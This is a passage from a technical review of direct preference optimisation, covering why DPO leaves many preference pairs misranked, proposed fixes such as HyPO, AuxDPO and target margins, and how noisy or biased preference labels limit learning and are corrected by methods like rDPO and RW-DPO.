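Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with three random seeds for each model. They followed 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly.

In the five-epoch Pythia run, the loss fell steadily and the relative margins grew. But when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had moved into the right order. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was well into overfitting. At the best checkpoint, most of the pairs that the policy ranked correctly were ones the reference model had also ranked correctly.

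To see why the loss can fall so far without changing the order, write the loss on a single pair as $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta+c))$, where $c=-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is again the reference model's lead for the rejected answer. The loss decreases as $\Delta_\theta$ grows, and at $\Delta_\theta=0$ it equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

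The next table shows this calculation for $\beta=0.1$. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. The last column gives the gradient weight when the two answers become equally probable.

| Reference lead for the rejected answer | Loss needed to flip | Gradient weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The flip condition restates "the policy margin is at least zero" in terms of the loss. It shows how low the loss must go, but it can't prove that training will fall short. If 80% of raters agree on each pair, no model can achieve an average loss below 0.50 on fresh labels, which is far above the 0.127 needed to flip a pair with $c=20$.

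Leads of this size are common. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 47 nats on a version of UltraFeedback. Small differences in the model's confidence about each token can add up to large gaps when answers are long. This fits what Chen and colleagues observed: the hardest pairs to learn contained much longer answers than the easy ones, though the easy pairs also tended to have clearer preferences.

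If a pair starts in the right order, any loss below 0.693 means that the policy's lead for the preferred answer has grown since the start of training, so the order can't have reversed. Averaging the loss over a dataset therefore mixes pairs that are ranked correctly at a loss of 0.6 with pairs that are still ranked wrongly at 0.01.

DPO can nevertheless correct many rankings on narrow data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained Ministral-8B on legal preference pairs and scored it by total log-probability. On one test set of 373 pairs, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7%, and two further seeds gave similar results. On another set of 156 pairs, it rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning with the same data and training budget reached only 60.3% and 58.3%. DPO may do well here because rejected answers in such data share recognisable faults, such as unsupported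 claims or stock refusals, so the same change to the model can correct many pairs at once. Preferences about general conversation have less in common. The 60% figure describes particular models and datasets, and DPO can exceed it on others.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the gradient weight. They use "premature satisfaction" to describe pairs whose weight has shrunk because the policy has improved on the reference model, although the policy still ranks them wrongly. Their example is the pair used earlier, whose weight fell to 0.119 while the pair was still misranked.

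The severity depends on $\beta$, since the weight is $\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight falls to 0.119 after an improvement of 2 nats when $\beta=1$, 20 nats when $\beta=0.1$ and 200 nats when $\beta=0.01$. With $\beta=0.01$, a pair that starts with a 50-nat deficit still has a weight of 0.38 when the policy begins to rank it correctly. The early loss of weight is then a mild handicap, and the main obstacle is how much the policy has to change.

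Pessimistic pairs remain even with a better reference model. Yuan and colleagues calculated reference margins on the UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the raw model, a fine-tuned one and one further trained with SimPO. The better-trained models had fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic under the SimPO-trained model. The margins were based on total log-probabilities, while SimPO optimises the per-token average, so some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the preferred answer is longer.

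Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one line of code. It replaces the reference margin in the loss with zero whenever that margin is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep their DPO target, and pessimistic pairs get a target of zero. This adaptive margin needs no extra information. Chen and colleagues had briefly suggested something similar for IPO, with a margin for each pair that depends on its reference margin.

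For a pair with a 20-nat deficit and $\beta=0.1$, HyPO raises the initial weight from DPO's 0.50 to 0.88. When the two answers become equally probable, the weight is 0.50 under HyPO, compared with 0.12 under DPO.

The cleanest test compared DPO and HyPO on Llama-3-8B-Base, with the same starting checkpoint, reference model and $\beta=0.01$. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs ended at 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO, so clipping improved ranking but still left about four in ten pairs in the wrong order. The average policy margin on pessimistic pairs also rose faster and further with HyPO. In a direct comparison of the two models' answers, the judge preferred HyPO's 55.9% of the time.

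Yuan and colleagues report a larger headline gain for HyPO, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks. But those runs also use a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtract a constant margin of 10 nats from every pair. The AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Base show how much each component contributed.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
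| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Clipping only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Clipping and constant margin | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| Clipping and SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| All three | 34.7% | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% |

Clipping accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained over DPO in the length-controlled win rate. With clipping alone, HyPO scores lower than SimPO on that measure. The SimPO-trained reference contributes about as much as clipping does. The ablation has no run that pairs this reference with ordinary DPO, so the reference may be useful without clipping.

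Clipping also removes part of DPO's correction for length. In the earlier example with a 200-token preferred answer, HyPO replaces the reference margin of −89 with zero, so the pair has a large weight until the longer answer has the higher total probability. If the preferred answer is shorter, the reference margin is likely to be positive, and HyPO leaves it unchanged. HyPO therefore gives extra weight mainly to pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. This could make the model write longer answers, which would be consistent with clipping raising the raw win rate by 6.6 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 4.5.

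Yang and colleagues tested the same clipping on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline for their own method. Clipping reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their method. They used a newer judge for this test than for their DPO baseline, so the result doesn't show whether clipping beats DPO on that model.

### When DPO and RLHF have different optima

Yang and colleagues trace misranking to the derivation of DPO itself. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair in the dataset correctly, which requires

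$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model prefers the rejected answer too strongly, the KL penalty outweighs the reward, and the best policy under RLHF still favours the rejected answer. On this account, DPO has a different goal in such cases, because its loss keeps falling as the relative margin grows.

Under Bradley–Terry, the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the raters' preference, so the inequality is equivalent to $\Delta^*>0$, the condition that defines idealised ranking accuracy. The inequality is useful, but it does not mark where DPO and RLHF diverge. Chen and colleagues showed that the two methods have the same optimum whatever the sign of the reference margin, provided that the training labels reflect the true split among raters.

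RLHF and DPO have different optima when the dataset has a single label for each pair. For the earlier pair, with a 20-nat deficit, 80% agreement and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF with the true rewards gives a final policy margin of −6.1, as does DPO trained on labels in an 80:20 ratio. But if the dataset contains only one label for the pair, favouring the majority's answer, DPO has no finite optimum. IPO was designed to avoid this weakness.

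The same happens to a pair that satisfies the inequality. With a reference margin of zero, the RLHF optimum is +13.9 and the single-label DPO optimum is again infinite. The paper assumes true preference probabilities when it proves that the methods agree, but single labels when it proves that they disagree. This change of assumption accounts for most of the disagreement.

In principle, this kind of divergence does not harm ranking, because with a correct single label and unlimited training, DPO would eventually order the pair correctly even where RLHF would not. In practice, the gradient shrinks and training ends before that happens. Yang and colleagues also make this practical argument, which closely matches premature satisfaction.

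They also estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, but that number depends on the scale of the rewards. The average correction in their data, the reward difference divided by $\beta$, was only 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under a Bradley–Terry model, this would mean that raters were split 50.5 to 49.5 on a typical pair. With reward differences this small, the condition is roughly that the reference margin is positive, so 45.5% is close to the share of pessimistic pairs. If raters typically agreed 80% of the time, the correction would be 13.9 nats, and about a third of pairs would violate the condition, assuming the reference margins are roughly normally distributed.

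To test the effect of a poor reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which raised the share of pessimistic pairs to between 53% and 60%. They then trained the resulting models on the remaining pairs. DPO achieved length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for their own method, constrained preference optimisation. They also tracked the share of pairs with a positive relative margin but a negative policy margin. This share began at zero, rose as the policy improved on the reference model, and then fell as the policy came to rank more pairs correctly. With DPO, many pairs kept a positive relative margin but stayed in the wrong order.

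Their method subtracts a target margin from the DPO score gap:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The formula is meant to increase the gradient weight when the reference model assigns both answers a low probability. Applied literally to whole answers, however, it gives absurd values. An answer with a log-probability of −50 contributes a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, which would fix the gradient weight at 1 for every pair. The reported results change noticeably as $\gamma$ goes from 0.1 to 0.4, so the trained version probably uses something milder, such as per-token probabilities. The experiments support using stronger weights when the reference model is bad, but they are weaker evidence for this particular formula.

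### A policy that cannot fit every preference

Real models share their parameters across all prompts and answers, whereas the idealised calculation treats each pair separately, as if the model could set the probability of every answer independently. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when no setting of the parameters can express the true rewards, DPO finds the closest implicit reward the model can express. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the true and implied chances of winning, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it is compared in the data.

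Their example has one prompt, three answers and a single parameter $\theta$. The true rewards of the answers are 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is best. The policy is

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{Z}\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big)$$

and starts at $\theta=0$, with each answer at 33%. Raising the probability of the first answer relative to the third necessarily lowers that of the second.

Suppose nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third. The true reward difference is 1, and DPO matches it by setting $\beta\theta=1$. With $\beta=1$, the three probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%. The second answer, which is the best, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If most of the data compare the first answer with the second instead, DPO sets $\theta=-0.5$. The best answer then gets 51%, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

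Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons drawn from the true preferences and an exact minimum of the loss, so this failure does not come from wrong labels, too little data or stopping training too early. RLHF with accurate rewards would avoid the fall in average reward, because it maximises reward over the available policies.

The example also limits ranking accuracy, because no training method can make this policy rank all three pairs correctly. With a negative $\theta$, the policy ranks the answers second, third, first, which gets two of the three pairs right. With a positive $\theta$, it ranks them first, third, second, which gets only one right.

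It is less clear how much limited capacity affects large models. A model with billions of parameters can fit a few tens of thousands of training pairs, and the late rise in accuracy in the Pythia run suggests that this model had the capacity to correct many of its errors. But the theory concerns whether a model can express the right reward for every possible prompt and answer, which is harder than fitting the training pairs. Limited capacity is therefore a better explanation for errors on new pairs than for the failure to correct training pairs.

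Gopalan and colleagues propose a modification called AuxDPO. It adds a trainable number to the score of each answer in the dataset, so that the score gap becomes

$$\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})+\delta_w-\delta_l$$

In the common form of the loss, the method learns a target margin $\delta_l-\delta_w$ for each pair, which may be negative. A penalty restricts the $\delta$ values to combinations that, to a first approximation, would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. Without the penalty, the method could fit all the labels by adjusting the $\delta$ values alone, and the policy would learn nothing.

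In the three-answer example, the permitted adjustments add the same amount to the first two answers and any amount to the third. The rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express approximately, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is a permitted adjustment. The policy moves to $\theta=-0.5/\beta$ and favours the best answer, even if comparisons between the first and third make up most of the data. This is also the RLHF solution under the local approximation that the method relies on.

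AuxDPO also outperformed DPO in experiments with language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by checking whether the policy scored the preferred answer higher. Relative to the starting model, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, it fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. When training and test pairs both came from RewardBench 2, the 8B model's gains were larger and closer together, at 56% with DPO and 67% with AuxDPO.

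AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem. But its extra variables may also help in other ways, such as by absorbing labels that are hard for the policy to fit, so the improvement can't all be credited to the cause the theory describes.

### What a target margin can change

A target margin can correct the low targets that DPO gives to pessimistic pairs. Adding a target $\gamma$ to the DPO loss moves the optimum to

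$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\gamma\right)$$

For the pair with a 20-nat deficit, 80% agreement and $\beta=0.1$, any $\gamma$ above 0.61 puts the optimum in the right order. A 50-nat deficit requires $\gamma$ above 3.61. A constant large enough for the worst pairs would also apply to pairs that would be ranked correctly without it, which is a good reason to set the margin separately for each pair. HyPO's clipping is equivalent to setting $\gamma=\beta c$ on pessimistic pairs. This exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so the optimum has the right order whenever a majority of raters prefers $y_w$.

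The drawback is that the optimum moves an extra $\gamma/\beta$ nats away from the reference model, which the KL penalty in RLHF would have prevented. This is desirable if the reference model's preference was a mistake, but not if it contained useful information, and we can't tell which from the reference margin alone.

A margin does less to overcome limited training time. Since DPO's gradient weight starts at 0.5, a margin can at most double a pair's initial influence. It can matter more later, when DPO's weight would have faded, but it doesn't reduce the distance a pair has to move, which might be 50 nats. Chen and colleagues found that validation loss began to rise before most misranked pairs had flipped, and a larger margin for those pairs does not by itself prevent overfitting.

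A margin also cannot give a policy more capacity. In the three-answer example, lowering the weight of the dominant comparison could raise the number of correctly ranked pairs from one to two, but never to three. Margins that vary between pairs can change which preferences the model fails to satisfy, but a constant margin cannot be set to favour particular preferences. If a pair looks misranked because of length, it is better to change the score, as SimPO does.

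All of this assumes that the label is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO pushes the trained model towards the worse answer harder than DPO does.

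## How errors in preference labels limit what can be learned

A preference label can point to the worse answer for several reasons. An annotator may reverse a label by mistake, but these random slips average out over enough data. Annotators may also want different things, so a single label can record a real but minority preference. This disagreement isn't an error, but it limits how well any ranking can match individual labels. Annotators can also share a bias, for example towards long answers, which repeats the same error on many similar pairs. This error doesn't average out, so the model learns it.

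### How often raters agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five each. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

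In samples of annotator disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, differences in verbosity contributed to 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and prompts with more than one valid reading to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, such as hallucinations, contributed to only 14% and 24%. A single pair could have several causes. Disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from taste and vague prompts, and less from careless annotation.

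Majority voting hides how annotators' votes were split. A reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured answer an average 66% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called ties. Training on every individual vote reduced that average to 58%.

Published agreement figures are often high because they come from filtered data. The usual measure, quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

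| Labels | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | 0.27 | – |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | 0.89 |

The ratings in the second row come from *HelpSteer2* (2024). For the third row, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) kept the three most similar votes on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three were far apart, and removed the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Wang and colleagues also kept the three closest votes and dropped large disagreements before computing the figure for HelpSteer3-Preference. A kappa of 0.89 shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but not how often people agree.

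Simple agreement rates are easier to interpret. In *TaP* (2025), which tested a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples. They agreed with AI labellers at about the same rate, and in one case on 90%. The AI labellers agreed with each other on more than 90%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites error rates from earlier work of 19–37% for human labels on MT-Bench and 21–37% for reward models on several datasets. But when the "correct" answer is another person's vote, such error rates include honest disagreement.

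The rate at which raters agree doesn't distinguish labelling errors from real differences in preference. If each rater independently chooses a particular answer with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 80% gives $q\approx0.89$ for the more popular answer. This could mean that all raters prefer that answer but mislabel 11% of the time, or that they make no errors and their preferences are split 89 to 11.

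### Random flips shrink margins

The standard noise model assumes that each label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use it, and it holds exactly when a system flips labels on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, the observed share is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$$

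Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the majority still prefers the same response in the observed labels, but by a smaller margin. Even a unanimous preference has an observed share of only $1-\varepsilon$, so the log-odds a model can learn from observed frequencies are at most $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$.

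| Flip rate | Cap on log-odds | Largest rise in margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 22.0 nats | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 1.39 | 13.9 nats | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 0.85 | 8.5 nats | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 0.41 | 4.1 nats | 25 times as many |

The last column is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which Chowdhury and colleagues derive as the factor by which the data must grow to reach a given quality of policy with their corrected loss. Label errors scale the signal by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the amount of data needed to average away the noise grows with the inverse square of the signal.

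The cap matters for ranking because DPO has to overcome the reference model's preference. In the earlier example with a 20-nat deficit and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum corrected the order only if more than 88% of raters agreed with the label. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the true share must be almost 98%. If 20% are flipped, even unanimous raters produce an observed share of only 80%, so the optimum cannot correct the order. Random flips at these rates don't reverse the majority preference in the data, but they can stop the policy from adopting it.

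These statements apply to averages over many labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 20% of labels flip. A single label then favours the less popular answer 38% of the time, up from 30% without flips, and the majority of five labels does so 28% of the time, up from 16%. The cap also doesn't apply to a model that memorises individual labels.

### Why perfect accuracy is the wrong yardstick

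A perfect ranker always puts the majority's choice first, but a test label comes from one rater. On a pair with split $p$, the ranker matches the label with probability $\max(p,1-p)$, so its expected accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

If annotators split 90:10 on half the pairs and 60:40 on the other half, a perfect ranker, which always picks the majority's choice, has an expected accuracy of 75%. If 10% of the labels are also flipped at random, its expected accuracy falls to 70%.

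Agreement between raters bounds this ceiling. When two raters are drawn independently from the same population, their agreement rate can't exceed the ceiling. If they agree 80% of the time, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if opinion on every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and 89% if every pair has the same split. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain accuracies below 60% on datasets where agreement is anywhere near 80%.

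Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose all raters agree on every pair, but 20% of the test labels are flipped at random. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly then scores 62%, and one that ranks 90% correctly scores 74%, so a real gain of 20 points is measured as 12. Small reported gains in accuracy may therefore understate the real ones, although they are also harder to distinguish from chance.

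### Errors with a common cause

Suppose 60% of people prefer the better answer, but 20% of the labels come from a source that always picks the worse one because it is longer. Only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the labels then favour the better answer, so most favour the worse one. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would instead leave 56% favouring the better answer.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves error bounds for a setting in which a share of the labels comes from an arbitrary bad source. In these bounds, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks as the dataset grows, but a term proportional to that share remains.

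A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows why correcting for the overall rate of flipped labels is not enough. In its linear model, the direction of the parameter vector determines the order of each pair, and its length determines the size of the margins. The angle between DPO's learned direction and the true one averaged 0.59 radians when flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, against 0.38 when flips were random. rDPO, which corrects for a single flip rate, reduced the overall error in both cases but left the angles the same, so it corrected the size of the margins without improving the order of the pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) likewise found that noise-corrected DPO did well under random flips but lost this advantage when an attacker chose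 which labels to flip.

Biases of this sort are common in AI labels. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, tends to favour its own answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human annotators chose the second answer 5 percentage points more often than the first, a much smaller position bias than earlier work had found in AI judges. AI labellers that agree with each other more than 90% of the time may do so because they share such biases.

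### What happens when labels flip

Gao and colleagues measured how much label errors harm DPO in a controlled experiment. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used a 770-million-parameter model to generate eight answers to each prompt and grouped the answers into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a chosen rate of error, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the starting model.

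The experiments tested random flips, errors that were more likely on close pairs, and labels from a noisy copy of the reward model. At equal error rates, all three did similar harm on summarisation and dialogue. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise and did harm at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The steep drop fits the table above, where the number of labels needed rises from 25 times the number needed with clean labels at 40% noise to 100 times at 45%.

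None of the noise types that Gao and colleagues tested favoured a particular feature such as length, so their experiment doesn't show that a bias is as harmless as a random error. They also found that a larger $\beta$ or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did not reduce the damage, while filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some types of noise.

A target margin does not by itself protect against flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair and found that DPO and SimPO, which uses a target margin, lost accuracy fastest among the methods it compared. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested the dynamic margins of Sun and colleagues with flipped labels. Their method's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels fell from 52% when 5% of labels were flipped to 31% when 30% were flipped, though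 the test used only 80 prompts.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Write $u=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the gap between DPO's implicit rewards, and $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$ for its loss. Mitchell's conservative DPO, or cDPO, uses label smoothing, which treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)$$

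The gradient weight of cDPO is $\sigma(-u)-\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at $u=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, the same cap as before, and is negative beyond it, so cDPO has a finite target much like IPO's. This prevents extreme margins, but on average smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already reduced. If 20% of the labels for a unanimous preference are flipped, the observed share is 80%, and smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.2$ lowers the optimal preference probability to 68%.

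Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO (robust DPO) to undo the shrinkage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This works because the noisy loss, averaged over label flips, equals the clean DPO loss. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which gives the expression above, and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives the same expression with $u$ and $-u$ exchanged. In the average, the terms in $\ell(-u)$ cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(u)$ is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}=1$.

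For the pair with a 20-nat deficit, 90% agreement and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimum has a policy margin of +2.0 when the labels are clean. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the margin is −9.5 under DPO, −14.1 under cDPO and +2.0 under rDPO. Debiasing, as in rDPO, can therefore in principle correct a ranking that cDPO's label smoothing makes worse.

The correction for label errors gives each pair a gradient weight of $\sigma(-u)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is larger than DPO's on every pair, including those with wrong labels. The weight stays above $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ however large $u$ becomes, so the loss on a single label has no lower bound. The correction relies on errors cancelling across many pairs that share parameters, so it doesn't help a model flexible enough to fit each label separately.

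Weng and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood with the noise-adjusted probability, whose loss is $-\log\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(u)\big)$, also achieves a near-optimal rate under random flips, so debiasing isn't necessary in theory. This loss has a very different gradient from the debiased loss, as these weights for $\varepsilon=0.2$ show.

| $u$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Noise-adjusted likelihood |
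|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Both losses assume the same noise and are justified on average, but they weight pairs very differently when the policy strongly contradicts the label, as at $u=-5$. rDPO gives such a pair its largest weight, while the noise-adjusted likelihood gives it almost none, because under the policy the label is more likely to be flipped than correct.

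Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment and a classifier supplied the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps on these noisy labels, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. This is a favourable case because all the pairs reflect the same simple preference, so their errors can easily cancel.

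### Estimating the reliability of each label

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, replaces the common flip rate with a reliability weight $w$ for each pair. The modelled probability of the observed label is

$$w\,\sigma(u)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-u)$$

With $w=1$ this is ordinary DPO, with $w=\tfrac12$ the label has no effect, and with $w=0$ the model learns the opposite preference. Unconstrained weights could cancel or reverse any label, so the method adds a penalty on $t=-\log w$. The penalty is $\lambda t-t^2/(2a)$ up to $t=a\lambda$ and constant after that. Its initial slope keeps most weights at exactly 1. Because it eventually stops growing, the method can still fully reverse a label that is contradicted strongly enough.

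The method starts by training with plain DPO. It then divides each pair's implicit reward gap by a robust estimate of the gaps' standard deviation, and lowers the weight of pairs whose labels the model contradicts by more than a cutoff. It continues training with the new weights and repeats the process. In the language-model runs, the cutoff was 0.85 standard deviations and suspected pairs kept weights above one half, so the method reduced their influence without reversing their labels.

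PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, also relies on the policy's own margins. It mixes a loss for the recorded order, a loss for the reverse order and a loss that pulls the pair towards a tie, in proportions that depend on how far the pair's margin is from the running average.

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, averaged over three seeds, with a reward model as the judge.

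| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss and cDPO made it worse. The methods that judge each label held steady, but detecting flips can't explain all of their advantage. Both also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. And PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance: with 20% flips, flipped pairs received 20% of the total correction. Something else about its loss, perhaps the restraint it puts on large margins, must have improved the answers. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests, where a flipped pair scored as more suspicious than an unflipped one 73% of the time with 20% of labels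 flipped.

RW-DPO's corrections were better targeted, with 26% to 51% of the pairs it flagged having flipped labels. It still caught only about 30% of the flipped pairs and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the correctly labelled ones. In the linear simulation, where only clear-cut pairs were flipped, 91% of its flags were right. RW-DPO's theoretical guarantees do not cover the settings used for the language model.

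*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold on held-out data so that the predicted set of outcomes contains the observed one at a chosen rate. The method trains a first policy on part of the labelled data and calibrates the threshold on another part. It then checks whether one order or both are plausible for each new, unlabelled pair. If only one is, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(u)=1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the probability the method allows for the opposite order. With $\tau=0.2$, the target is again $u=1.39$. If both orders are plausible, the loss is lowest at $u=0$, which favours neither.

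On rankings of six answers with Qwen3-8B, this caution barely changed accuracy, with 66.6% of pairs ranked correctly compared with 66.5% for DPO. Liu and colleagues also prove that it can introduce a bias that adding more unlabelled pairs does not remove. A bias in the original labels can also carry over to the new pairs, because the first policy supplies their direction.

### A hard lesson or a wrong label

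All the DPO-based losses above depend on the pair only through $u$, so they treat a hard pair and a mislabelled pair with the same $u$ identically. A larger target margin on misranked pairs helps only with the hard ones.

As the policy improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of the pairs it appears to misrank. Suppose true preferences are unanimous and 15% of labels are flipped at random, independently of the policy's own mistakes. A policy that ranks 65% of pairs correctly contradicts the label on 40% of them, and a quarter of those labels are wrong. At 90% correct, it contradicts the label on only 22% of pairs, but 61% of those labels are wrong. Extra weight on misranked pairs would therefore be mostly useful early in training and mostly harmful late. If the policy memorises wrong labels during training, those pairs stop looking misranked, and a method that looks for misranked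 pairs will miss them.

Even someone who knew the true preference could not always tell whether a label had been flipped. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% of labels are flipped, a label for the other answer is equally likely to be a flip or a genuine minority preference. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. When the prior probability of a flip is one half, even the best test errs with probability $\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer a given answer. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires log-odds of about $\log n$ on each pair, or odds of about 20,000 to 1 for 20,000 pairs.

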